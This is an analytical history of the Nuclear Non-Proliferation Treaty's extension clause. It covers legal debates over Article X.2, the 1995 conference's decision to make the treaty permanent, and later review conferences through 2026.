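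The effect of a rolling extension also depends on how the treaty renews. If it continues by default, governments can reasonably expect it to survive the end of each period, so they have less reason to hedge. If it needs a fresh majority each time, they face the risk that it will lapse at the end of every period.

### Could the conference end the treaty or attach conditions?

Shaker concluded that the conference had no legal power to terminate the treaty and could only choose among the forms of extension. Graham agreed, citing the State Department's 1968 evidence to the Senate, which described the conference as a meeting to decide "how much longer the treaty should continue".

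George Fischer gave the main contrary opinion in his 1971 book on non-proliferation. He argued that the clause, though ambiguous, allowed a majority to end the treaty after 25 years. Graham tried to reconcile this with his own view by writing that a majority could choose a date on which the treaty would end but could not end it at the conference itself.

In practice this distinction makes little difference. Graham conceded that a one-week extension would be technically permissible, though contrary to the spirit of the clause. A majority that wanted to end the treaty could therefore have done so after a short delay. Bunn counted a short extension among the ways the parties could withdraw as a group.

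Graham argued that the conference could not make the extension depend on disarmament, or add any other new substantive condition, without amending the treaty. The parties had agreed in advance only to let a majority choose the treaty's length. Every nuclear-weapon state could veto an amendment.

That rule protected the nuclear-weapon states from new legal duties, but not from political pressure. A majority could still grant a short extension and make clear what it expected before agreeing to another. The proposal for a two-year extension took this approach, with a second conference in 1997 to see whether the nuclear powers had concluded a test ban.

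The weakness of the plan was that a second conference might have no power to extend the treaty. The clause mentions one conference, 25 years after entry into force. Bunn saw a strong case that another would be illegal. If so, a two-year extension could have ended the treaty in 1997. The Office of the Chief State Law Adviser rejected as too broad the argument that Article X.2 would revive at the end of each fixed period and give the parties the same three options again. Shaker had also written that there might be no further extensions after a single additional period.

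The parties could always have made a new agreement to prolong the treaty, but a new agreement, unlike the vote under Article X.2, would not have bound the states that opposed it. The states that agreed in 1968 to let a majority decide had agreed to only one such decision.

Bunn thought a second extension conference would be unlawful, so he proposed that the 1995 conference authorize all the periods of a rolling extension at once. A later meeting could only stop the series, not extend the treaty. This works well if the treaty continues by default, but if each new period needs a positive vote, the later meeting looks very much like a second extension conference.

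The South African lawyers proposed to give that vote to the review conference held near the end of each period. They argued that the treaty implied this power, because the option of several periods would otherwise have no effect. They added that if all the parties accepted this interpretation, their later practice would establish it under the law of treaties. But because every party had to accept it, a single government that objected could dispute whether the treaty was still in force.

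### What if the conference decided nothing?

The clause has no rule for what happens if the parties fail to decide on an extension, and by the late 1980s some governments were speaking as if the treaty would lapse. In June 1988 Rajiv Gandhi, the prime minister of India, which had never joined the NPT, told the UN General Assembly that the treaty "expires in 1995". He called for a new treaty that would commit the nuclear powers to eliminating their weapons by 2010. That October the delegate from Nigeria, which was a party to the NPT, said that non-nuclear-weapon states might have no incentive to support extending the treaty "when it expires in 1995" unless they received binding assurances against nuclear attack.

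Graham wrote his article to rebut these statements. He argued that the clause obliged the parties to choose how long the treaty would continue, and that if the conference reached no decision, or a boycott prevented it from meeting, the treaty would remain in force until a majority of the parties agreed otherwise.

Graham relied mainly on what governments had said while negotiating the clause. Egypt had told the committee in February 1968 that it could accept the new text if the text had general support and could not "in any way make possible the termination of the treaty" after 25 years. He added that no country in the negotiations had argued for the treaty to end then, and that several had thought it dangerous to allow the possibility.

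Graham was general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, although he wrote in a personal capacity. At the January 1995 preparatory meeting, he described indefinite extension as one of the major objectives of American foreign policy, according to the United Nations record. He was also open about his view that talk of expiry gave the treaty's critics a way to extract concessions.

Graham's evidence is uneven. Egypt's statement is valuable because it was public, addressed this point and came before the text was final, but it records only one delegation's understanding. The State Department's evidence to the Senate shows only what the United States believed. Switzerland had asked for a definite period with a decision on renewal at the end, which is hard to reconcile with a general intention that the treaty would continue automatically. The wording does not clearly favour Graham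 either, since a treaty that the parties must "extend" sounds like one that would otherwise end.

The clause's timing, however, is strong evidence against automatic expiry in 1995. The clause called for a conference 25 years after entry into force, which meant on or after 5 March 1995. Graham, following the practice of review conferences, took the permissible dates to run until 4 March 1996, and the conference opened on 17 April 1995. If the treaty had expired on its twenty-fifth anniversary, the delegates would have had nothing to extend, so it must have stayed in force at least until the conference could act.

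This does not prove that the treaty would have survived a conference that met and failed. Bunn's article supports either view. He warned that the treaty's bargain would be lost if the parties did not extend the treaty in 1995, but he also thought they might have to suspend the conference while negotiations on a test ban continued. Suspending it would have made sense only if the treaty remained in force in the meantime.

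Whether the treaty would survive a deadlock affected how hard each side could bargain. Suppose that 80 of 170 parties wanted permanence, 50 wanted a rolling extension and 40 wanted a short one, leaving every option short of the necessary 86 votes. On Graham's reading, the treaty would continue with no end date, and the supporters of permanence would have most of what they wanted without winning a vote. If deadlock instead caused the treaty to lapse, they would have the most to lose, and the other 90 governments could demand concessions for preventing it. UNIDIR's *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2023) records that proposals for 25-year rolling periods, a single 25-year period and a shorter one were circulating before the conference opened. No court had ruled on what would happen if no proposal won.

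## How the 1995 conference made the treaty permanent

The NPT's parties met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995, and on 11 May they made the treaty permanent without a vote. Six months earlier, American intelligence analysts had found only about 60 governments firmly in favour of permanence, well short of a majority. By the last week of the conference, 111 had co-sponsored a proposal for it.

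### Two years of preparation

The parties held four preparatory meetings, in May 1993, January 1994, September 1994 and January 1995. At the first, they moved the conference to New York from Geneva, where all earlier review conferences had been held. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025), in *A subtle call to greatness*, trace the idea for the move to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Only 84 of the 140 parties had attended the 1990 review conference. Since Article X.2 required a majority of all parties, the same rate of attendance in 1995 would have meant winning over more than four-fifths of the states present. Small states found it easier to attend in New York, where more of them had diplomatic missions, and American officials thought most of the 1990 absentees could be persuaded to support permanent extension.

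The September 1994 meeting went badly for the Western governments. Iran, backed by many non-aligned states, asked how the conference would choose among several proposals, in what order it would consider them, and how it would reconcile seeking consensus with majority voting. Western delegates resisted these questions because answering them would have meant treating the alternatives to permanence as serious options, according to the Acronym Institute's account of the conference, *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995).

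Two months later the CIA's *NPT Extension* (1994) put the number of parties at 166, which made 84 a majority. Its analysts sorted the governments roughly as follows:

- about 60 firmly supported permanence;
- 20 to 25 more had said they would support it, and another 20 were leaning that way;
- about 25 opposed it or were leaning against it;
- about 35 African states were undecided or had not made their views known.

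Even if every government that had promised support kept its word, the total would have been only 80 to 85. The analysts thought a simple majority was achievable if the United States and its allies kept up a high-level diplomatic effort, but they thought consensus was unlikely and saw growing momentum for a single 25-year extension. They warned that supporters of permanence might have to choose between a narrow majority for permanence and near-consensus for a fixed term.

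The American effort grew over the following months, and the nuclear-weapon states made several concessions just before the conference. On 4 April Britain announced that it would withdraw its free-fall nuclear bombs by the end of 1998. Two days later, at the test ban negotiations in Geneva, Britain and France stopped asking for an exemption for safety tests. On 11 April the UN Security Council unanimously adopted a resolution on protecting non-nuclear-weapon states from nuclear attack, with a common statement from all five nuclear powers.

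The CIA's report of 10 April 1995, subtitled *A Challenging Endgame*, listed about 92 supporters of indefinite extension, some 30 more than in January and just enough for a majority. The analysts still considered the result uncertain. Some supporters might stay away, abstain or settle for a second choice, and growing support for a shorter extension could draw in other states. The analysts were also unsure about the conference's president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, because a colleague's recent speech suggested that Sri Lanka disliked permanence.

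Most parties understood that the majority's choice would bind them, and the analysts were confident that there would be no mass withdrawals even if a permanent extension passed narrowly. Iran and Egypt, the only states that had hinted at leaving over the decision, had both backed away from the idea. Opponents could threaten to withhold their approval, but hardly anyone believed they would leave the treaty.

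### Counting the parties and the votes

Accounts of the conference give different attendance figures, mostly because they count different things. ACRONYM reports that 175 of the 178 states then party to the treaty attended, and the conference's *Final Document* (1995) lists 175 by name. North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal in 1993 and then suspended it, declared on 9 May that it would not take part in adopting decisions. That left 174 states taking part in the extension decision, the number Craig and colleagues give for attendance. Some accounts also mention 179 parties, a figure that dates from a few months later.

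du Preez (2026), in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, gives a different total again: 175 parties, of which 11 were absent, with 89 votes needed. Jean du Preez was a member of the South African delegation and is a valuable witness to its decisions, but on this point the official list is the better source. A majority of 178 is 90. With 175 states present, that was just over 51 per cent of the room, so the effort to raise attendance had removed most of the penalty for absent states.

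Estimates of support during the conference also depended on what counted as support. Of the 116 states that spoke in the opening debate, Rauf and Johnson (1995) counted some 80 that backed permanent extension "in one way or another" and 10 that opposed it, seven of them Arab. Du Preez cites a survey by two advocacy groups that found 63 to 73 delegations in favour of unconditional permanent extension and about 92 undecided or preferring something else. Both counts can be right if some of the 80 wanted disarmament commitments in return.

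Canada, meanwhile, was collecting signatures. When the deadline for proposals passed on the evening of 5 May, the conference had three drafts before it.

Canada's proposal was the simplest, a decision that the treaty should continue indefinitely. It had 103 sponsors, including Canada, and eight more joined later. The total of 111 was 21 more than needed for a majority.

Mexico, the only sponsor of its draft, also accepted permanence but wanted to pair it with disarmament commitments and a stronger review system. Its delegate said afterwards that the conference had incorporated parts of the Mexican text into its decisions.

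Indonesia and ten other states proposed extending the treaty for rolling 25-year periods, and three more states joined them. Malaysia, one of the sponsors, argued that this would in effect extend the treaty indefinitely while giving the parties a legal occasion to judge whether the nuclear-weapon states were disarming.

Another 49 of the states attending sponsored none of the drafts, among them China, Egypt, Kenya and South Africa.

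Du Preez doubts that the signatures Canada collected would have turned into votes. He recalls non-aligned delegates who admitted privately that they had signed without instructions from their capitals, and he thinks most non-aligned delegations would have voted for some form of rolling extension. Twenty-two of the 111 sponsors would have had to defect to deny indefinite extension a majority. That many defections seem unlikely in an open vote, where each defector would have publicly abandoned a proposal it had sponsored, but much more plausible in a secret ballot.

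### The quarrel over secret voting

Delegates at the preparatory meetings had agreed on every rule of procedure except the one on how to decide on extending the treaty. They still did not agree on it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 April, the weekend before the conference opened.

The Western and Eastern European states wanted a roll call, in which each government would vote publicly. Most non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot and complained of strong-arm tactics by the United States, France, Australia and others. US Vice President Al Gore told the conference that a secret ballot would undermine the "democratic spirit" of the decision. The CIA's analysts had given a more practical reason in their April report, writing that public voting would help keep wavering governments on the American side.

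Delegates agreed to vote on all the proposals at once, but not on when to eliminate the least popular. In a hypothetical first ballot, 80 states might choose permanence, 50 a single fixed term and 45 a rolling extension. If the option with the fewest votes then dropped out, the conference would lose the rolling extension, even though both other groups might have accepted it as their second choice. According to ACRONYM, delegates assumed that a 25-year rolling extension was many governments' fallback and wanted to keep it from being eliminated early. The CIA's April report likewise advised against any rule that would eliminate in the early rounds fallback options acceptable to Washington.

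The conference opened under provisional rules, and Dhanapala set out to find a compromise. On 26 April he told reporters that the two sides were "very strongly entrenched". The conference finally adopted its rules on 10 May. They provided for a simultaneous written ballot, although everyone knew by then that no ballot would be held.

### Why the non-aligned states did not unite

More than a hundred of the treaty's parties belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, enough to carry any option they could agree on, but they had little in common on this subject. Only about 60 countries had nuclear facilities, and many non-aligned governments regarded the treaty's duration as a remote question on which they could trade their support for aid or commercial favours. The CIA noted in its April report that about a dozen French-speaking African states tended to follow France. In South-East Asia, attempts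 to form a common position against permanence seem to have ended in January, when the Philippines came out in favour of it.

Opponents of permanence favored different alternatives. Onderco lists three: a "green-light" rolling extension, which would continue by default; a "red-light" rolling extension, which would need a new vote for each period; and a conditional extension, which would depend on progress in disarmament. Other states wanted one further fixed term, after which the treaty would expire.

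The choice was awkward because the non-nuclear-weapon states depended on the treaty for their own security. The red-light version offered them more leverage but risked ending the treaty. In 1994 the CIA had described the green-light version as roughly equivalent to permanence. Governments that feared losing the treaty therefore had good reason to avoid the red-light version and little to gain by fighting for the green-light one.

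The opponents also ran out of time. Senior non-aligned officials met in New York just before the conference, where South Africa worked against a common position favouring 25-year periods. The foreign ministers did not meet until 25 to 27 April, in Bandung, Indonesia, when the conference was already in its second week. The Bandung meeting produced the group of 14 "like-minded" states behind the Indonesian draft.

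American pressure made it even harder for opponents of permanence to organize. An American-led rescue had just helped Mexico through a currency crisis, and Mexico's ambassador, Miguel Marín-Bosch, had for years been a leading critic of the nuclear powers. Craig and colleagues describe firm messages from President Bill Clinton to Mexico and Egypt. Venezuela's ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat, resigned in protest in the final week because his government had retreated from its opposition to permanence. The supporters' strategy was to deal with non-aligned governments one at a time. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, said they had looked for "fertile valleys", countries that might agree, while isolating the "salient peaks" of opposition.

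### South Africa's principles

South Africa had dismantled a small nuclear arsenal before joining the treaty in 1991. At the January 1995 preparatory meeting it presented the legal opinion on rolling extensions, and many delegations took this as a statement of its policy, although that policy was unsettled. In February foreign ministry officials recommended a rolling extension in 15-year periods, with a positive vote before each one, but the minister never approved their memorandum.

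The decision came at a meeting in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April, which du Preez attended. Foreign Minister Alfred Nzo preferred a limited extension, and his adviser Abdul Minty argued for a single fixed period. Deputy President Thabo Mbeki disagreed with both. He thought the treaty was too important to put at risk, and proposed that South Africa support permanent extension together with principles that would have moral weight without endangering the treaty. Du Preez and his colleague Peter Goosen drafted the principles overnight, along with ideas for strengthening the review conferences.

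Nzo presented the plan to the conference on 19 April. South Africa supported indefinite extension "in principle" and rejected any condition that could end the treaty. The principles would be a "yardstick" for judging every party's record at each review conference. Nzo also opposed a vote because he thought a decision by simple majority would weaken the treaty.

Dhanapala saw this as a way to give critics something on disarmament without shortening the treaty's duration. He asked the South Africans for a first draft and took it into private talks with about 25 delegations. The text went through 11 versions before the group agreed on it on 3 May. Indonesia also took part, and *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) credits it, alongside South Africa, with insisting that the decisions form a single package.

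The private talks weakened the public ones because senior diplomats left the committee responsible for reviewing disarmament to join the president's group. The committee never resolved its disagreements. Non-aligned states wanted a programme of future disarmament, while the nuclear-weapon states wanted credit for what they had done since 1990. The conference ended without a final declaration on how the treaty had worked.

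### Egypt and the Middle East

Egypt's main concern was Israel, which had not joined the treaty and which most governments believed had nuclear weapons. Early in 1995 Egypt said that it could not support making the treaty permanent unless Israel joined. Israel would not commit to joining before there was peace in the region. US Vice President Al Gore tried to reassure the Egyptian government, and in March President Hosni Mubarak said that Egypt would stay in the treaty whatever happened.

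Egypt had given up its threat to leave, but it could still refuse to agree to a decision without a vote. Fourteen Arab states submitted a draft resolution to put pressure on Israel. The United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's three depositary governments, offered a milder one in its place, which called on all Middle Eastern states outside the treaty to join it "without exception" but did not name Israel. Iraq's delegate complained that the United States had refused to name Israel unless the text also named Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, the other non-parties in the region.

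The negotiators were still changing the text on the last day. The draft endorsed the Middle East peace process as a contribution to a zone free of nuclear weapons, and Dhanapala read out an amendment that also credited "other efforts". Syria and Lebanon refused to endorse even the amended version while Israel remained outside the treaty.

### The decision of 11 May

The meeting of 11 May began two hours late, shortly after midday. Dhanapala joked that the delay was meant to intensify the drama, according to the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). He then told the delegates that a majority for permanence clearly existed, that a vote was therefore unnecessary, and that he would take the three decisions as adopted if he heard no objection. Nobody objected. The conference adopted the Middle East resolution in the same way a few minutes later,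 and the sponsors of the three rival drafts did not pursue them.

The wording of the extension decision allowed governments that opposed permanence to accept the decision. It declared that "as a majority exists among States party to the Treaty", the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely". Dhanapala was asking opponents to acknowledge that most other parties wanted permanence, which was much easier than asking them to change their minds.

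Each side also had a reason to avoid a vote. Some supporters of permanence had told the Americans beforehand that winning by a bare majority would alienate too many states. The opponents expected to lose, and a public vote would have put them on record against the United States without changing the outcome. The delegates also still disagreed over whether to vote in secret.

Some states did not support the result, however. Malaysia's delegate said immediately afterwards that the decision lacked the conference's consensus and that a secret ballot would have produced a different outcome. Nigeria could not support permanence but would not "stand in the way of the majority". That afternoon, Libya rejected any extension at all, according to the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Verbatim Record of the 18th Meeting* (1995). Tanzania said it had joined the compromise with "understandable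 reluctance".

Iraq went further and called the decision a "tyranny of the majority" reached without proper voting. Its delegate argued that the procedure did not conform to Article X.2, which requires a majority of the parties to take the decision. The argument has some basis in the text, since a president's announcement that a majority exists is not a vote. But 111 governments had sponsored indefinite extension in writing, and Iraq complained several hours after Dhanapala had given delegations the chance to object.

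### What the package contained

| Text | Main provisions | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Decision 1, on reviews | Review conferences every five years, with preparatory meetings in each of the three preceding years | Political |
| Decision 2, on principles and objectives | A test ban treaty by 1996, talks on ending production of nuclear material for weapons, and continuing reductions in arsenals | Political, though it restates some existing treaty duties |
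| Decision 3, on extension | The treaty continues indefinitely | Legal, binding every party |
| Resolution on the Middle East | All states in the region to join the treaty; a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Political |

The parties lost the chance to vote on the treaty's future, but Decision 1 gave them more occasions to hold the nuclear-weapon states to account. Preparatory meetings would begin in 1997, normally last ten working days each, and cover ways to carry out the treaty as well as procedure. Review conferences would judge the past five years and identify further steps.

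The test ban was the only disarmament measure in Decision 2 with a deadline. Talks on a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in weapons, were to begin immediately and finish soon. The nuclear-weapon states were to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals, with elimination as the ultimate goal. Malaysia and others had pressed for more deadlines without success.

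Much of Decision 2 aimed to prevent proliferation, which suited the nuclear-weapon states. Suppliers of nuclear material and equipment were to require recipient states to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. That put pressure on India, Israel and Pakistan, which had facilities outside international inspection. The parties also agreed to support stronger IAEA inspections, including a better ability to detect undeclared nuclear activities.

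Only Decision 3 changed anyone's legal obligations, and it bound all 178 parties, including those that disliked it. The conference had no power to add duties, so the other texts created no new legal obligations. They were what ACRONYM calls a "politically binding package" of promises that governments were expected to keep and could expect criticism for breaking. Article VI, which requires parties to negotiate on disarmament, was legally binding before the conference and remained so afterwards.

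Some governments described a stronger link between the texts. Iran's delegate called it a "conditional indefinite extension" of the treaty. Belize compared the nuclear-weapon states to trustees and suggested that the other states could revoke the trust if they broke their promises. The wording of Decision 3 does not support either reading. Its preamble emphasizes the first two decisions, but the sentence that extends the treaty contains no condition. Missing the 1996 deadline for a test ban would not have brought back a fixed term.

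The text ties the Middle East resolution even more loosely to the extension, because Decision 3 does not mention it, but the resolution's political importance was much greater. Kimball and Rydell think it was necessary for extending the treaty without a vote, and the PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension and Prospects for the NPT 2026* includes the view that the proposed zone was one of the conditions of the deal. The Arab states could not have enforced such a condition by reopening the treaty's duration.

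### Power, networks or a bargain

Craig and colleagues attribute the result to American power. The end of the Cold War had left the United States as the only superpower, which they argue gave it a stronger reason to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and more means to do it. Non-aligned governments could no longer resist American pressure by turning to Moscow. The United States sent 58 people to the conference, compared with 25 to the 1985 review conference, and its Department of Energy paid for a representative of Palau, a Pacific microstate, to attend. One American official boasted that "we've helped to kill the NAM", the Non-Aligned Movement.

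This explains a good deal, especially why the United States could get a permanent treaty in 1995 when the two superpowers could not in 1968. It explains the timing less well. The Soviet Union had been gone for nearly three years when the CIA found only about 60 firm supporters, and its analysts did not think American predominance would produce a majority unless Washington worked for one.

Craig and colleagues also write that the United States outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states. Since 111 states sponsored permanent extension, this can be true only if many of them signed against their own preferences. Du Preez's recollections and Taylhardat's resignation suggest that some did. Others supported permanence for reasons that had little to do with American pressure. Bangladesh, a neighbour of India, argued that doubts about the treaty's future would weaken it, and that permanence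 would also make the nuclear-weapon states' legal duties permanent. Italy, which had led the opposition to an unlimited treaty in 1967, said that the spread of nuclear weapons to new owners had become a greater danger than the arms race.

In Onderco's explanation, which Craig and colleagues summarize, the United States succeeded because its network of diplomatic, trade and military ties let it draw on allies to lobby governments, divide the opposition and win over doubters. Canada, for example, collected the signatures, France had influence in French-speaking Africa, and Goosen kept in private contact with a Canadian counterpart so that each knew what the other's political group was doing. But such networks did not guarantee support. Papua New Guinea sponsored the Indonesian draft even though it belonged to the South Pacific Forum, which had endorsed permanence. The Caribbean states' regional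 organization had also endorsed permanence, but only half of those states had committed themselves individually by April.

Craig and colleagues accept that the network account fits the evidence, but they consider the network a by-product of American predominance. That predominance may explain the network's reach, but it does not explain which governments would agree or who could persuade them, and a vote count depends on both.

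South Africa is the hardest case to attribute to either pressure or conviction. Craig and colleagues point to its need for American investment. Du Preez says no South African or American official ever gave him evidence that pressure had swayed Mbeki, whose reasons he calls moral. But Du Preez was part of the delegation and has an interest in its reputation. His account also shows that letters to President Nelson Mandela from Clinton and the retired American general Colin Powell prompted the Pretoria meeting. American lobbying therefore seems to have brought the question to Mbeki, while the idea of combining permanence with principles was South African.

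The third explanation is that the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the treaty's end date in exchange for promises of disarmament and closer scrutiny. Westdal called this bargain "permanence with accountability", and Kimball and Rydell also describe the extension this way. Some delegates' statements support this explanation. Kenya had hoped for a 25-year rolling extension and signed none of the drafts, but its delegate said it would readily have sponsored permanence if the three decisions had been offered together from the start. Iran, which had opposed permanence for months, said that the other two decisions had been instrumental in avoiding a vote.

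The objection to the package is that the nuclear-weapon states conceded so little. Craig and colleagues regard it as a way for the losers to save face, and the Philippines, which supported permanence, called the first two decisions "sugar-coating". The Clinton administration already favoured a test ban, so promising one by 1996 required little change in its policy, and the package did not oblige any government to destroy a warhead by a given date.

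The CIA counted 92 supporters before South Africa announced its principles, so the campaign had probably come close to a majority without them. The president's group agreed on the principles two days before Canada submitted its draft, and some of the draft's later sponsors may have signed because they knew a package was coming. The package mattered most to governments such as Kenya and Iran, which had not signed and could have insisted on a vote. Without it, the treaty would probably still have become permanent in an open ballot, but with dozens of parties recorded against it.

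## What permanence gained and what it gave up

In the PIR Center's survey *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025), former Egyptian foreign minister Nabil Fahmy calls the 1995 decision "a big mistake". He argues that it relieved the nuclear-weapon states of all pressure to negotiate seriously on disarmament, and that rolling 25-year extensions would have been better. Another respondent, Robert Einhorn of the Brookings Institution, thinks the decision made the treaty more secure, although he accepts that many non-nuclear-weapon states believe it let the nuclear powers "off the hook".

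Fahmy's complaint, which many other critics share, rests on four claims:

1. The pending decision on the treaty's length gave non-nuclear-weapon states bargaining power.
2. They used it to win concessions.
3. Permanence took it away.
4. Disarmament slowed as a result.

The evidence gets weaker further down the list.

### Bargaining over a treaty they needed

The non-nuclear-weapon states tried to use the extension decision as leverage. At the 1990 review conference, a group led by Mexico sought to link the treaty's extension to a ban on all nuclear tests. In September 1994, the non-aligned states listed the steps that would help the extension conference succeed, prominently including a completed test ban. Mallin (1995) describes both episodes in *CTBT and NPT* and adds that the US government rejected any formal link but accepted that progress on a test ban would make permanence easier to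 obtain.

Most of the non-nuclear states wanted the treaty to continue, which made it difficult for them to press the nuclear powers to do more. Mallin considered whether they might adjourn the conference until the nuclear powers had done so. Adjourning would have applied the most immediate pressure, but he called it a high-risk option because the nuclear powers might try in good faith and still fail. The other states would then have to decide whether to put the treaty itself at risk.

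Such a state could accept little risk. Suppose, for illustration, that it values the treaty at 10 and a test ban at 2. A hard line makes sense only if it raises the chance of getting the ban at least five times as much as it raises the chance of losing the treaty. If it makes the ban 30 percentage points more likely, the state can accept an added risk of collapse of up to 6 points. A state with a neighbour that might build a bomb would value the treaty more and could accept even less risk.

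But these states did not have to threaten the treaty's survival. The nuclear-weapon states wanted permanence, and the others could refuse it while offering a rolling extension that continued by default. This threat was smaller and much more believable, so the first claim holds up reasonably well.

### What the pressure won

The best evidence of concessions is the series of announcements shortly before the conference, including the British and French decision to stop asking for safety tests. Pressure over the NPT's duration also helped lead the nuclear-weapon states to drop a proposed clause that would have allowed an easy exit from the test ban after ten years. The Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000) treats the announcements as part of the effort to secure permanence, and their timing is hard to explain otherwise.

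Whether the deadline produced the test ban itself is less clear. Negotiations had begun in January 1994, after a UN resolution that none of the nuclear-weapon states resisted. The United States wanted a ban mainly to obstruct new nuclear powers, and it hoped to include India, Israel and Pakistan. China had said it would not join before 1996, and Mallin thought French participation depended largely on domestic politics. Britain argued the reverse, that the prospect of a permanent NPT would give it the confidence to conclude a test ban. The deadline probably improved the terms of the ban and may have hurried the talks, but several governments had their own reasons to want a ban.

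### What became of the 1995 promises

China tested a nuclear weapon four days after the parties made the NPT permanent, and France resumed testing that September. Both nevertheless signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) when it opened in September 1996, so negotiators met the one firm deadline in the 1995 package.

The CTBT has never entered into force because some of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The Russian scholar Alexei Arbatov told the PIR Center in 2025 that nine had not done so and that the treaty was in effect a moratorium. Egypt is one of the nine, and Fahmy attributes its refusal to ratify to the consequences of the 1995 decision.

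More than thirty years later, the promised treaty on fissile material does not exist. An early draft at the 2026 review conference included language about moratoriums on producing the material. Later drafts removed or weakened that language, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

The Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Andrey Belousov, a diplomat from Russia, which was one of the 1995 resolution's three sponsors, told the PIR Center that its provisions remained unimplemented. A UN conference on the zone first met in late 2019, and Israel is still outside the NPT. According to UNIDIR, the Arab states hold that they agreed to permanence because of the resolution, which gives them a particular grievance.

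The parties also promised "systematic and progressive" reductions in nuclear arsenals. Public estimates put the number of warheads worldwide, including retired weapons awaiting dismantlement, at nearly 40,000 in 1970, about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, roughly 40,000 in 1995 and about 12,000 today. These estimates are rough, especially for Russia.

These totals fit the fourth claim badly. Arsenals grew by about three-quarters between 1970 and the mid-1980s, while the NPT's future was still undecided, and they have fallen by more than two-thirds since the treaty was made permanent in 1995. Relations between Washington and Moscow explain both the growth and the decline much better than the duration clause does. The deadline was also too distant to worry anyone for most of the fixed term, and many of the later cuts were to weapons that the end of the Cold War had made surplus.

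Critics have a stronger case about recent years. Reductions have slowed, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and nearly all nuclear-armed states are modernizing or expanding their arsenals, according to BASIC's *Envisioning Future Pathways for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026). But these changes came a generation after 1995, as relations among the United States, Russia and China worsened. The 1995 decision may have removed a small obstacle to them, but it is hard to argue that the decision caused them.

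### Review conferences without a deadline

The 1995 package was supposed to replace the deadline with closer scrutiny, but the 1998 preparatory meeting ended with agreement only on basic procedure, ostensibly because the United States and Egypt disagreed about the status of the Middle East resolution. The Acronym Institute thought the deeper cause was that the nuclear-weapon states "seemed to regret having agreed to so much in 1995" and were resisting any new mechanism that others might use to pressure them.

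The 2000 review conference agreed on a final document for the first time since 1985, and it included 13 practical steps towards disarmament. The non-nuclear-weapon states obtained these steps even though they no longer had a decision on the treaty's duration to bargain with, which counts against the claim that permanence left them powerless. But they could not make the steps last. At the 2005 review conference, the American delegation would not accept them as the starting point for further commitments, and the conference failed.

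Hartwell and Spilman (2026), in *The False Binary*, trace the outcomes back to the first conference. The table adds the result for 2026.

| Conference | Agreed final document | Result or main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | Short declaration supporting the treaty |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament |
| 1985 | Yes | The most divisive issues went into a separate text |
| 1990 | No | Test ban |
| 1995 | No | Disarmament, although the parties adopted the extension package |
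| 2000 | Yes | 13 steps on disarmament |
| 2005 | No | Status of the 13 steps; the Middle East |
| 2010 | Yes | 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | No | A proposed conference on the Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | No | Iran |

Two of the four conferences before 1995 produced an agreed document, compared with two of the six since. The numbers are too small to show that permanence made agreement harder. The 1990 conference failed over a disarmament measure when the extension decision was only five years away, so an approaching deadline did not guarantee flexibility. Goodman points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that the last three conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue. A vote on the treaty's length might have given governments more reason to settle those disputes, or it might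 have added another.

Agreed documents are a poor measure of progress. Hartwell and Spilman cite earlier work that found little correlation between what governments agreed at the conferences and what they did afterwards. Du Preez, who helped draft the 1995 principles, now describes the key agreements of the successful conferences as "long forgotten, if not shredded".

### The 2026 conference

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, with Vietnam's UN ambassador, Do Hung Viet, as president. Diplomats from 130 states took part, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), though the treaty has 191 parties.

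Disputes over Iran dominated the conference from the first day, when the United States led a long objection to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in 2025 and again in February 2026. The final draft contained a line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping a reference to Iran. Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities.

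Do never asked the conference to adopt the draft. He said afterwards that "no one blocked consensus", because he had seen there was none and wanted to remain neutral. The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China opposed adopting one part of the text alone. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also names Iran among the states that blocked it. The parties did agree to hold the next conference in 2031.

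The successive drafts are better evidence of leverage than the final breakdown is. The first draft ran to 13 pages and the last to eight. The five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments on reducing their arsenals and their reliance on them, even while accusing one another of arms racing and secret testing. By the fourth revision, the text no longer included criticism of modernization, a call for a successor to New START, or the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Non-nuclear-weapon states had relied on that principle since 1995 to argue that permanence applied to the treaty and not to the arsenals.

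The other states did win something. They defeated an American attempt to remove support for the CTBT, and the final draft stressed the need for the nuclear-weapon states to ratify it and provided for face-to-face discussion of those states' national reports at the next conference. Even so, Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* calls the draft a very modest document. This is the best support for the third claim, because the nuclear-weapon states could weaken the text without putting the NPT's existence at risk.

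They also faced little pressure from the prospect of failure. Do called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", and the American delegate said the conference might have seen "the end of the relevancy" of the review process. But the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that every legal obligation under the treaty remained in place.

### A treaty without the nuclear powers

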